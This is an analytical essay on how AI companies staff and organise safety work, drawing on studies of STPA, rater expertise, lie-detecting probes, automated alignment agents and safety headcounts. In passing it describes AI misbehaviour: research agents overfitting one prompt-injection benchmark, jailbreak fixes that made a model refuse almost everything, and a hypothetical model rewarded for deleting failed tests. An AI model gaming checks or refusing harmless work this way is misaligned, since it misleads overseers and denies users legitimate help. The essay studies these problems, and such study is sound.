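Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how far STPA has to change for AI. They applied it to a program that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, another that sets insulin doses and a third that generates images. Most of the steps carried over, but the analysis had to allow for control shifting between the person and the program. A doctor who is free to ignore the sepsis warning controls how the program is used, but if the hospital requires her to act on every warning, the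 program in effect controls her. They also added a cause of accidents that engineers don't usually consider for systems with fixed abilities. Retraining or an update can give a model new abilities that its safeguards don't cover.

For image generators, which people can use in countless ways, they advise analysing one specific use at a time, such as making and publishing a storyboard. This makes the analysis possible, but somebody still has to think of the uses that matter.

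Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. But they invented the method, and their examples come mostly from aircraft, spacecraft and other machines whose software doesn't learn. STPA also can't be used to determine which hazard is most likely. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found because the necessary data weren't public. They also acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure from the same documents. Finally, the method can't settle whether a product should exist. Applying it to software that guesses people's gender from photographs could make the software slightly safer, but wouldn't answer the objection that nobody should automate this.

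A safety engineer can't do any of this work alone. To analyse the insulin program, the lead researcher met with two reinforcement-learning researchers every month for eight months, one of whom had developed algorithms for insulin dosing. An AI company that hires someone like her will need to give her a similar amount of its researchers' time.

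## Tests of whether expertise changes the result

The safety engineer who analysed the insulin program had regular help from two reinforcement-learning researchers, and we can't tell what they would have found without her. In a direct test, several teams of capability researchers and several teams of safety specialists would work on the same safety problem, with equal time and access to the model. Judges would compare the results without knowing which kind of team produced each one. Researchers don't seem to have run this experiment. The closest substitutes are a survey, some comparisons of people who rate harmful answers, a small auditing contest and two experiments with AI agents that do research.

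### Knowing the terms and worrying about the risk

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. All the experts had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and about two-thirds were academics. Field asked how well they knew several terms from alignment research and from machine learning.

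| Term | What it means | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky's idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
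| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend on which | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% |

The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and 63% had at most heard the name, which leaves 16% who knew a little about it.

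This gap is real, but it is partly one of vocabulary. About four in ten experts didn't know the term "empirical risk minimisation" either, though it describes much of what people do when they train a model. Someone can discover that a model resists being switched off without knowing what alignment researchers call that behaviour.

People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

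Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a stronger claim, citing the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they differ in their exposure to safety ideas. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it.

The way Field recruited participants makes this harder to work out. Most of the safety researchers came from a single safety fellowship, so they probably knew the terms and worried about the risk before the survey. There were very few of them, and their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests a group of seven. Even a group that small could produce much of a weak correlation if its members' answers to both questions were far from everyone else's. About one in ten of the people Field invited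 took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

The survey did include a small experiment on cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Afterwards people worried slightly more, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is very different from working on a safety team for a year.

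Even if learning about alignment makes people worry more, that wouldn't show that they do better safety work, which the survey didn't measure. The most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a company that hired people for their concern alone might lose some technical skill.

### Who judges an answer harmful

Expertise is easier to test when people have a specific task, such as deciding whether a chatbot's answer is hateful. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) treated belonging to a group as a form of expertise on abuse of that group. In January 2024, they had 225 people attack a Google DeepMind chatbot, each with a specific assignment, such as making it produce a stereotype about Black women while it helped with a story. In half of the attacks that targeted a demographic group, the attacker belonged to that group.

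Other participants then rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Members of the targeted group judged that it had in 50% of the hate-speech conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper also gives a combined figure for outsiders, as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Neither can be the average of 41% and 41%, so the separate figures are safer.)

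The group's own members and outsiders objected to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more willing to excuse a conversation because the chatbot had added a disclaimer, but also more likely to object when it failed to challenge something offensive the user had said.

Group members had no significant advantage as attackers. This suggests that matching matters more when choosing raters than when choosing attackers, which is useful for a company with a limited budget. But only 17% of the conversations in this comparison had ratings from both members and outsiders, and there was no independent answer to check the ratings against. Members flagged more hate speech, but whether they were more accurate depends on whether their opinion should count for more, as Weidinger and colleagues think it should. They also hired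 doctors and fact-checkers to rate answers in their own fields, but they compared matched raters with outsiders only on hate speech and stereotypes.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, compared ordinary raters with professionals. They had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and kept 104 raters after removing careless ones. In-house trust-and-safety experts labelled the same conversations. The experts and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed on 34% of them. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of all the conversations, and only the majority of ordinary raters did in 4%.

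Some of that gap may come from majority voting. If 45 of the 104 raters (43%) think a conversation is unsafe, the majority vote still labels it safe. A company could be stricter without hiring any experts by reviewing every conversation to which at least a third of the raters object. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so comparing the crowd's labels with theirs partly measures how closely the crowd follows company policy. The study shows that the choice between experts and a crowd can change the verdict on about a third of difficult conversations, but it can't show which group was right.

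It also gives a reason not to assume that a demographic group has one opinion. On one measure of agreement, Latine raters agreed with one another the most, while on two others White raters did. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a later study of how people rate images, divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A result above 1 means the group's members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Millennial men scored 1.06 and Generation X men 0.98, so knowing that a rater was a man of a certain age was little help in predicting which images he would find unsafe.

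The chatbots in STAR and DICES are long out of date, but harm is still difficult to rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that harm ratings of prompts with the same dangerous meaning could differ by 100 points when the wording changed. It argues that raters may not know enough about subjects such as nuclear reactors to judge the danger, and so react to how a prompt looks. That is plausible, but the differences alone don't show that engineers from a nuclear plant would rate the prompts more consistently. Companies could test this by giving such engineers the same pairs of prompts.

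There is little sign that red teams have brought in experts from outside computer science. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), none of 22 practitioners reported working with such experts on red teaming, though a few had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects.

### Access and skill in audits

A rater sees only a conversation, whereas an auditor may be able to look inside the model. In the 2025 contest to find a planted objective, the only team that failed was the one without the training data. We can't tell from this whether access matters more than expertise, because only one team lacked the data and its members might have failed even with it.

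To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of access to training data, an experimenter would need experienced and inexperienced teams, some with the data and some without. Even five teams of each kind would mean 20 teams. Using a computer program as the auditor is much cheaper, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this to measure the value of access by itself. The program, called a probe, is trained on labelled transcripts to detect when a language model is lying. In some trials it receives only the model's output, and in others it also receives a hidden layer, a set of numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

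Each score below is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Training transcripts | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Giving the probe access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than giving it 30 times as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. How much this access helped also depended on the model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma, which left little room for improvement, but only 0.78 on Mistral.

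This is good evidence that access can matter a great deal to an auditor whose skill stays the same. It doesn't show how much a better auditor would gain, because using a larger probe isn't comparable to having more experience. Somebody also had to know that hidden layers were worth looking at. A company can grant access in an afternoon, while expertise takes years to build, so it makes little sense to hire a skilled auditor and then withhold the training data.

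### Agents against 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents, with no person directing them, can fix the kinds of failure auditors look for. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures in small language models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

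Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the small model and wrote a short paper about it. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the result, and the agent shared the scores with the other four and then tried again.

For each failure there were three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. If the untrained model scored 0.4 and the retrained one 0.7, the method had closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares:

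$$\text{overall} = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

This scoring is harsh because a method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. Chen and colleagues chose it so that an agent couldn't win by improving on only one test. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

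The agents improved the score on all ten failures. For each failure, the model trained with their best method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap. It gave the model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct false statements rather than contradict everything.

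For the human comparison, Surge AI, a company with a pool of vetted experts, recruited 28 researchers. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and was paid $150 an hour. They produced 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested the ideas.

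The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. The scoring explains some of this gap, because an idea could score zero for leaving one benchmark unimproved. An agent that got a zero could see which benchmark was responsible and fix the problem in the next round, while the humans submitted a plan and never saw a result.

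Chen and colleagues therefore say this isn't a direct comparison. They also point out that the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the best would still look about eight points better than it was. The agents' success on the unseen benchmark shows that they weren't just lucky, but the comparison would still be fairer if the human researchers could run experiments too. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

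They also gave the agents a human idea as a starting point in thirty runs, which did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 attempts they were all trying similar things. Every run began with a survey of published research, which people had written, so these results don't show that human ideas are worthless. They suggest that one more idea from an experienced researcher adds little once agents have read the literature and can test methods easily.

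In an early trial on a large model, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the agent and retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the same ten failures, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

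### When the agents have no score to raise

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a less well-defined job. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an agent the main question of each. One paper, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resembles the old. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. Members of the original research teams then reviewed the agents' papers.

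The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They didn't get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and nearly all who answered the question about this had expected the agents to get stuck. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them two and one out of six.

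The agents started with sensible ideas, which the reviewers said resembled their own early ones. They tested these ideas on small or artificial sets of examples and dropped them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data, found that none worked and claimed that no such method could, which the Toronto reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

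Other AI systems had reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults, including the hand-picked examples. But they listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, though their own AI reviewer was still rejecting the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same problems.

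Two papers make a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose, as a possible source of bias, that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They published the reviews so that readers could check their interpretation. The original teams spent months on the questions, and no human newcomer attempted them in six days, so we don't know how a new graduate student would have done.

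The two experiments used the same model, so the task probably explains most of the difference between success and failure. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules for what counted as cheating, so the agents only had to raise a score and could retry whenever it was low. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, which may soon produce a different result.

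### The skills that become scarce

If agents can run experiments, companies will need relatively more skill in whatever agents still do badly. Suppose an alignment project takes ten weeks, seven for running experiments and three for choosing them and judging the results. If agents cut the seven weeks to one, the project takes four weeks, three of them spent on judgement. A team that ran ten projects a year could now run 25, but only if its judgement stayed as good while it made two and a half times as many decisions. The fast experimenters whom safety teams most wanted to hire in 2024 would then have less of an advantage.

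In the study by Chen and colleagues, people still supplied some of the judgement. In one test they let the agents work against a single benchmark for prompt injection. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two similar ones it closed 2% of the gap and made the model worse by 12%, so the gain was specific to the first benchmark. In a similar trial on jailbreaks, some of the highest-scoring methods made the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had a separate check that rejected these methods. Without it, the agents would have reported excellent progress even though the model was nearly useless.

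Someone therefore has to choose several good tests and think of what could go wrong while the scores rise. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. That makes people more valuable if they can suspect a failure before anyone has seen it, or if they have knowledge from outside AI. An agent can improve a model's score on a test of whether it refuses to help with biological weapons, but the agent still needs a test that a biologist would trust.

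Checking finished research may become harder too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Agents could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and a company could release a dangerous model because it believed the work. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment spotted the weaknesses easily, but they had spent months on the same questions, and a company that runs 25 projects a year won't have a reviewer with that experience for each one.

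Capability researchers need some of this judgement too. The agents failed to get realistic data and gave up on good ideas after weak tests, and an experienced capability researcher would have noticed both mistakes. So automation could make safety and capability researchers more alike in some ways, because both would spend most of their time deciding which results to believe. Safety researchers would still have to worry more about rare exceptions.

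Agents may also learn to judge research. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either of the bad papers, which is encouraging, though it may reject everything. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Chen and colleagues want to train models to predict new failures from what happened in earlier models. If that works, even the ability to suspect a failure could become less scarce.

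Researchers develop judgement about which experiments are worth running mostly by running a lot of them, including bad ones. If agents take over that work, new staff will have fewer chances to learn this way, and a company could end up with too few people who can check its agents.

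## How companies staff safety work

No large AI company publishes the number of people who do its safety work. The best-known estimate comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026). When the companies refused to give her figures, she asked Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers data on businesses, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That is at most 3.4% of the four companies' employees, who numbered more than 11,000.

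The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai probably missed people whose profiles don't mention safety. But it also included fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and few of those people can have been full-time employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said its own figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people reduce risks for a living, which may be right, though only Anthropic can check.

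### Fifteen people or two hundred

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of Olson's column, attributes about 200 of the 373 to OpenAI and two or three to xAI, which would leave roughly 50 for Google DeepMind. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an independent estimate of the whole field, estimates only 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 604 worldwide. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

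The two estimates of OpenAI's safety staff differ by 185, but the company surely didn't hire that many safety staff between them. The lower estimate covers technical safety research, so it wouldn't include someone who works full time on blocking fraudsters' accounts. Its author also judged the size of some teams from what they publish.

An imaginary company with 4,000 employees shows how far the definition can move the result. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

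| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 60 | 1.5% |
| The above, plus evaluators (40), people who enforce the rules for users (150) and security staff (150) | 400 | 10% |
| The above, plus everyone else whose work touches safety (600) | 1,000 | 25% |

If each of the last 600 people spends a fifth of their time on safety, they add 120 full-time equivalents, bringing the total to 520, or 13%. The company could truthfully publish any of these four percentages. Anthropic's reply to Olson, that safety is part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", supports using the widest count. That count is hard to interpret unless the company also says how much time people spend on safety and whether their managers reward them for it.

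Some jobs are hard to classify under any definition of safety work. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI advertised for someone to present the safety work of its Intelligence and Investigations team to the public and to senior leaders, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. That person may well teach outsiders something useful but won't prevent much harm. By contrast, the outside assessors who began work inside OpenAI in November do safety work but aren't on its payroll. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

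Counting by team doesn't help much. After the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, The Next Web noted that the work had gone to senior staff in other teams and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. An outsider who counted teams would have recorded a large cut in safety staff. (OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.)

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses publications rather than staff numbers, covering 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. This analysis is easy to repeat, but companies have commercial reasons to keep capability methods secret and to publicise safety results, so safety probably makes up a larger share of what they publish than of the work they do.

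Any count also goes out of date quickly. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives at least 5,000 employees, up from about 2,000 a year earlier. If Glass.ai's figure of 119 was right in March, the transfer of more than 100 technical employees that Anthropic announced in November would nearly double it.

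A small team can still have a large effect. Olson complains that one person wrote most of the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. She also mentions that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its Nobel-winning work on proteins. Headcount is a better guide to work that grows with the number of users, such as investigating misuse, than to research.

### Where the staff come from

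A company can add safety staff most quickly by moving people it already employs. In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which is more people than Glass.ai had found doing safety work of any kind at the company.

How well product engineers' skills transfer probably depends on whether they move into reliability, privacy or security. Reliability work means keeping a service running, and good product engineers already do a lot of it. Much of it isn't safety work unless the service is a monitor or a filter. Privacy is a bit further from what they already do. An engineer who built a feature knows where it stores people's data, but she may not know what the law allows the company to keep. Security is the furthest from her usual work, because she has to look for ways an attacker could get in. She could still be useful from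 the first week by fixing flaws that specialists have found, and a company with thousands of known flaws needs people to do that.

The August move tests only whether engineers can learn neighbouring kinds of engineering. To learn anything from it, Anthropic would have to compare the transferred engineers with security specialists after about six months, looking at both the serious flaws each group found and the number of flaws it fixed. No such comparison seems to be public.

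Fellowships bring in people from outside the companies. MATS has trained several hundred people since 2021, which is a lot for a field that had about 604 full-time equivalents in technical safety in 2025. Universities supply relatively few people because their specialist groups are tiny. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists groups of 15, 10 and 9 full-time equivalents.

Other safety staff come from trust-and-safety teams, which enforce the rules of social networks and other online services. They have watched abusers change tactics in response to new rules, which few machine-learning researchers have done. Companies also hire from one another, which does not increase the number of experienced people in the industry. OpenAI, for example, recruited the head of its Preparedness team from Anthropic in February 2026.

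### Searching among three million consultants

Consulting firms might employ people who could do technical safety work but have never considered it. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many there are in *How much technical talent is there?* They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that appeared to offer machine-learning consulting. These had 3.27 million employees, nearly all at 20 giant firms.

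One study used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many machine-learning researchers worked at 403 firms. Two people first rated 585 CVs by hand. The study used their ratings to choose keyword filters and instructions for language models, then combined the results in a statistical model to estimate the number of researchers at each firm. The middle estimate for the total was 1,121 researchers, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% confidence interval of 252 to 3,165.

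The range is wide for a good reason. On the hand-rated CVs, the method recognised 79% of the researchers and correctly rejected 92.6% of everyone else. That sounds accurate, but researchers are extremely rare among consultants. If the firms really employ 1,121 of them, simply flagging CVs with that accuracy would produce

$$0.79 \times 1{,}121 \approx 886 \text{ researchers} \qquad 0.074 \times 3{,}268{,}000 \approx 242{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

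The estimate therefore has to rely on prior assumptions about how common researchers are at a consulting firm. When Schons and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic, with those assumptions and without a language model to read the CVs, they estimated that nine of 2,000 employees were researchers. They call this implausibly low and recommend different assumptions for AI companies. This result doesn't prove that the figure for consultants is wrong, but I wouldn't rely much on any figure more exact than "hundreds or a few thousand".

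About half of the estimated researchers work at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, so a company looking for help should probably not start with the largest firms. Schons and colleagues also gave eight firms a three-day trial in the summer of 2025. The firms had to extend a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge so that it removed the knowledge one portion at a time. Three firms scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. The firms' prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour. The eight had volunteered, and more than half of the 97 companies that Schons and colleagues approached weren't among the 403 consultancies, so the trial shows that capable firms exist but not how common they are.

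Even the very good firms wanted someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction. These firms offer the experimental skill that safety teams wanted most in 2024, and AI agents are getting better at the same work. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30–40% on the trial task, but both models are now old, and the agents that beat the safety researchers' ideas in 2026 ran on a later Claude model.

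### Taking a capability job in order to do safety work

Companies can move capability staff to safety work only if some of those staff want to move, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether to take capability jobs. 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts about this, and the 11 who replied covered nearly the full range of positions.

One supporter thought that the skills a junior employee gained would probably do more good than her small contribution to capabilities would do harm. The employee could also ask to join the company's safety team, or steer her job towards safety projects once hired. Another supporter pointed out that companies will pay for capability work whatever a few worried people decide, and thought those people might as well gain influence inside the companies.

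One critic argued that capability work uses up time that alignment needs. In an example with made-up numbers, an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study and ten years with one, and humanity has five years after the first AGI before somebody causes a catastrophe. Researchers can solve half of the problem in those five years, so they must solve the other half before the AGI exists, which takes ten years. If capability researchers build an AGI in six years, the alignment work won't be finished in time. The argument is weaker for problems that nobody can study until the AGI exists.

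A third group thought that whether to take capabilities work depends on the job. One expert would avoid work on the main obstacles to AGI, such as making the training of large models more efficient, unless it clearly benefited alignment, but told students not to worry about their projects. Another thought it acceptable to take a junior job for the training, if the person stayed in touch with friends who worry about AI, or a senior job, if the person planned to use it to push for safety.

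Much of this depends on what would happen if the worried person turned the job down. Somebody else would usually take it, but the company presumably made its first offer to the person it thought would do it best. It also matters whether people who join to learn move to safety later or, as one of the experts warned, get promoted and stay where they are. Nobody seems to have tracked a group of such people to find out, though a company could do it with its own personnel records.

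### Who is left after people leave

A company's reputation affects who applies. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had gained most from AI professionals wanting to work somewhere that took risks seriously, and that its recruits included leaders from OpenAI. This is good for Anthropic's safety teams, but it may leave less careful companies with fewer people who worry about the risks.

Departures can also change a staff's average opinion without changing anybody's mind. For example, a department might have 100 people, 50 of whom are seriously worried about the company's models. If 20 of the worried people and five of the others leave over a year, the worried share falls to 40% (30 of 75). A manager who surveys the department every year might wrongly conclude that the company's safeguards had reassured people.

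A resignation may also change the minds of those who stay, because colleagues who respect the person leaving may take it as evidence that something is wrong. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, some with public warnings. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public objections have worked surprisingly well, partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they are on the wrong side and that hiring will get harder. If so, people with scarce skills have more influence when they threaten to leave than the size of their team suggests. But they can leave only once, and afterwards they can't see what the company is doing.

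Dismissals may have a different effect, making the remaining staff more careful about what they say to outside researchers. Tomek Korbak and the two other safety employees whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 warned that their firing was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account, and the three have an obvious interest in being believed. But the firings could make staff more careful even if they don't know who is right.

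David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking. He left because the speed of work there made that nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He wants AI companies to rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. These experts would also have careers outside AI to return to, which might make it easier for them to keep objecting.

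## Separate, embedded and merged safety teams

Where a company places its safety specialists affects whether they hear about a problem in time to object to a launch, and whether somebody with power listens to them. Specialists in a separate team report to a head of safety and serve the whole company. Embedded specialists work in a research or product team and report to its manager. In a merged organisation, safety staff usually keep their own teams, but those teams report to an executive who also runs research.

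Suppose a company is about to train a model to write software, but the program that scores the model's work gives it full marks if it deletes a test its code failed. An embedded safety specialist might notice the flaw while a colleague is still writing the scoring program, and fix it that afternoon. A separate team might not find out until the finished model starts deleting tests, when fixing the problem would take weeks of retraining. The head of a merged organisation could require a safety team to check the scoring before any training run starts, but she could also drop that requirement when the schedule gets tight.

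### The argument for each arrangement

The case for a separate team is about bias and about seeing the whole company:

1. People are worse at judging a system that they helped to build or will gain from releasing.
2. Some dangers are visible only to somebody who knows what several teams have found.
3. A team with its own head and goals avoids much of the bias, and can collect what the other teams know.
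4. Therefore a company should have a separate safety team.

Separate teams can miss a danger that is only apparent when their findings are combined. One team may find that a model has become good at breaking into computers, while another finds that the monitoring software misses some of what the model does. Each team could reasonably leave its own problem until next month, but anyone who knew about both would want to switch the model off immediately.

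A separate safety team risks being ignored. Its report may be accurate but arrive after the company has announced a launch date, and the product managers, who don't work for the head of safety, can go ahead without acting on it.

People who prefer embedding care most about timing:

1. Early decisions about data, scoring and design do a lot to determine how safe a model will be.
2. Those decisions are cheap to change at the start and expensive later.
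3. People who work on the project every day are the likeliest to hear about them in time.
4. Therefore safety specialists should work inside project teams.

An embedded safety specialist may gradually stop doing safety work, because the project's manager sets her tasks and pay. When the project runs late, he asks her to help finish it, and a year later she may be spending four days a week on ordinary engineering, although nobody decided to end the safety work. She may also have no colleague who knows enough about safety to tell her that her tests are too easy.

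The argument for merging starts from who makes the big decisions:

1. Research executives decide what to train and how to divide the computing power, and have a large say in when a model is ready.
2. A safety group outside research can usually only comment on these decisions.
3. An executive who is responsible for both research and safety can change them.
4. Therefore safety and research should share an executive.

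Safety can easily lose out in a merged organisation. The harm from a delay is fairly predictable and the harm from a danger usually isn't, so the executive in charge of both teams has a reason to choose speed whenever it conflicts with safety. The conflict is also harder for senior management to see. Heads of safety and research who are equals may have to take a disagreement to the chief executive, but if both report to the same vice-president, she can settle it without anyone above her knowing.

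Most advice to companies recommends a mixture. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* asked 12 experts whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI. Half agreed, but 11 of the 12 described some combination of a central team that sets standards and other staff who apply them. Intel, for example, has a council that reviews projects from start to finish, and one of its researchers suggested adding "champions" for responsible AI in individual teams. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership disagreed strongly with centralising, arguing that putting every project through the same checks is a drawback for complex projects.

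The article also warns that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but no authority. This seems right, but the panel gave opinions and didn't compare results, and several of its members run such programmes themselves. Some work for companies that mainly use AI, such as the clothing retailer H&M, where nobody has to decide how to train a frontier model.

### Three teams that OpenAI closed

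OpenAI has used versions of all three arrangements since 2023. Its Superalignment team started that July with great advantages for a separate team. Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike, was the company's chief scientist, and the team had the promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what the company had already secured, and AI companies keep buying chips. If a company triples its computing power every year, a fifth of what it has today is less than 1% of what it will have in three years:

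$$\frac{0.20}{3^3} \approx 0.7\%$$

OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even that. In May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Leike left, Fortune (2024) listed the team's missing computing power among the company's publicity problems. Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sutskever's rank evidently wasn't enough to get the team its share. OpenAI also needed money. Altman had said that month that he was prepared to spend billions of dollars a year to reach AGI but had to keep finding the funding (Fortune, 2024).

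OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. Critics thought the company had given up on the work. An essay in Lawfare argued that if Leike and others who left sincerely believed AI was very dangerous, they were abandoning perhaps the best place to do something about it, and would do so only if OpenAI had really dropped its commitment to safety. This overlooks another possible reason for leaving. Leike went on to lead alignment work at Anthropic, and he may have expected to achieve more there.

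In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. He thought the others had been "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. His count seems to leave out anyone OpenAI had hired since.

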